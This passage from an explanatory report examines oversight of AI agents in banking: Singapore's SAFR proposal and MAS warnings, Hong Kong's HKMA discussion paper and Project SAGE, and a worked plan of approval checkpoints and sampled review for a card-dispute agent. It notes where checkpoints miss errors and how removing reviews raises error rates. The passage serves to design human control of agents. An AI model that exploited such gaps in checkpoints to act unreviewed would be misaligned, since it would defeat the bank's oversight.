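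For the dispute agent, checkpoint software might approve and record a £60 refund to the card that made the payment, because this is within the agent's mandate. It would send a £600 refund to a person, along with the whole case, and block any refund to a new account. But if the sofa had cost £60, the mistaken refund would have passed, because the checkpoint tests whether the agent may act, not whether it has understood the complaint. The bank would still need to check a sample of the small refunds.

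Firms have tested SAFR in payments and treasury operations, wealth management and compliance reviews, and client engagement and advice, according to Xinhua. SAFR is still an industry proposal and, unlike MAS's October 2026 guidelines, doesn't set out supervisory expectations. MAS plans to consult on agents in 2027, so a Singapore bank that builds checkpoints now should make the limits and the rules for calling in a person easy to change.

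Customers are starting to use agents too. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports a warning from Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, that safeguards are still too weak for people to share their logins with agents. MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol, which would let banks check the identity and authority of a customer's agent. Without one, the dispute team may be unable to tell whether a customer asked her agent to contest a payment or the agent misread her statement.

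### Hong Kong's discussion paper and Project SAGE

The HKMA launched two separate initiatives on AI agents on 2 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) describes one of them, Securing Agentic Finance with Governance and Enablement (SAGE), which will study possible uses, ways to verify an agent's identity and authority, standards for connecting different firms' systems, and the law. The scenarios include personal shopping, corporate purchasing and payments between machines. An expert group from finance, technology, professional services and universities will support the work.

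The other initiative, a discussion paper on how banks should govern agents, is more directly relevant to review. It sets out the HKMA's preliminary views and invites comments. According to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, the discussion paper proposes that banks tell customers about agents, offer human help and review, keep human oversight meaningful and make agents' actions traceable. It creates no new obligations and doesn't modify or interpret existing ones, so it doesn't settle when the "early stage" in the HKMA's 2024 circular ends. In October the HKMA said the paper would discuss a registry of important agents, but it hasn't announced a requirement to keep one.

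Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed the paper but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. Now Finance reported that Paul Chan, Hong Kong's financial secretary, extended the usual rule on accountability to agents, so that the institution is responsible for what they do.

In the response on Contestability, graduate student Kerry Thornhill tests the HKMA's ideas on an invented loan application. An agent refuses the applicant because it has mistaken her freelance income for transfers between her own accounts. The refusal notice lists the excluded payments, so she can explain what they are, and a reviewer corrects the mistake from ordinary bank records. In another version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes the income, and the applicant asks why the rule exists. The reviewer can't answer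 by rechecking the calculation and has to ask whoever is responsible for the policy.

The dispute agent needs a similar arrangement. If it refuses a claim because the merchant supplied a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep, the customer has to know about the photograph before she can say that it shows a neighbour's door. The person who hears her objection must then be able to order the refund.

### Which approvals the dispute agent could lose

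Banks have published little detailed evidence to guide this choice. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about banks' claims because there is no clear definition of an agentic bank or way to measure the return. Survey results also differ widely. One survey reported by 信報財經新聞 found that 13% of Hong Kong financial institutions used agentic AI and another 56% planned to, whereas 80% already used agents in the Bank of England's full survey. The surveys probably counted different things. Even NatWest's complaint agent leaves the approval to a handler. Hong Kong's latest sandbox trials may eventually provide more detail because, according to the Hong Kong Government, they cover whole processes such as payments and insurance claims.

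The bank could start with this plan for its own agent:

| Step | If the agent gets it wrong | At launch | Later, with good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim and gather evidence | No money has moved | No approval | No approval |
| Block a card that the customer reports stolen | She has no card for a few days | No approval, because waiting helps the thief | No approval |
| Classify the dispute and refund up to £100 | The bank loses a small sum | One approval for both | Sampled review |
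| Classify the dispute and refund more than £100 | The bank loses a larger sum | One approval for both | Approval |
| Claim the money from the merchant | The merchant loses money until the bank withdraws the claim | Approval | Delayed execution and sampled review |
| Refuse a claim or take back a refund | The customer may be unable to pay a bill | Approval | Approval |
| Send money to a new account | The money is probably gone | Agent has no access | Agent has no access |

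Suppose 330 of the 500 daily disputes lead to small refunds, 110 to larger ones and 60 to a refusal or reversal. The agent also makes 200 claims a day against merchants. The bank then needs 700 approvals a day at launch instead of 10,000. At three minutes each, the 700 approvals take 35 hours. If the bank later checks only a tenth of the small refunds and a tenth of the claims, 223 checks remain, which take about 11 hours.

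Small refunds are the best place to begin because the £100 limit caps the cost of a mistake. A three-minute check costs £1.50 at £30 an hour. If a mistaken refund costs £40 on average and reviewers catch 70% of mistakes, checking saves money only when more than about 5% of refunds are wrong. For £600 refunds, it saves money when more than about 0.4% are wrong. The bank can measure the catch rate by giving reviewers false proposals, such as a refund for a payment that the merchant has already returned, as long as the queue holding them is not connected to the payment system.

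Approving an agent's earlier steps can make its later steps look safer than they are. Suppose the agent misclassifies 2% of disputes and reviewers correct all of them. Claims against merchants then start from the right classification, and perhaps 0.2% of them are wrong, or about two a week. If the bank stops reviewing the classifications and every misclassified dispute leads to a wrong claim, the rate rises to about 2.2%, or more than four a day, even though the agent is no worse at writing claims.

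To find out beforehand, the bank can run the agent on 1,000 closed disputes in a test copy of its systems, with nobody correcting it, and compare the results with how staff settled them. The copy can't supply a merchant's answer to a question that nobody asked at the time, so the bank should also remove one approval at a time in the live system and check whole disputes, from the customer's first message to the final payment.
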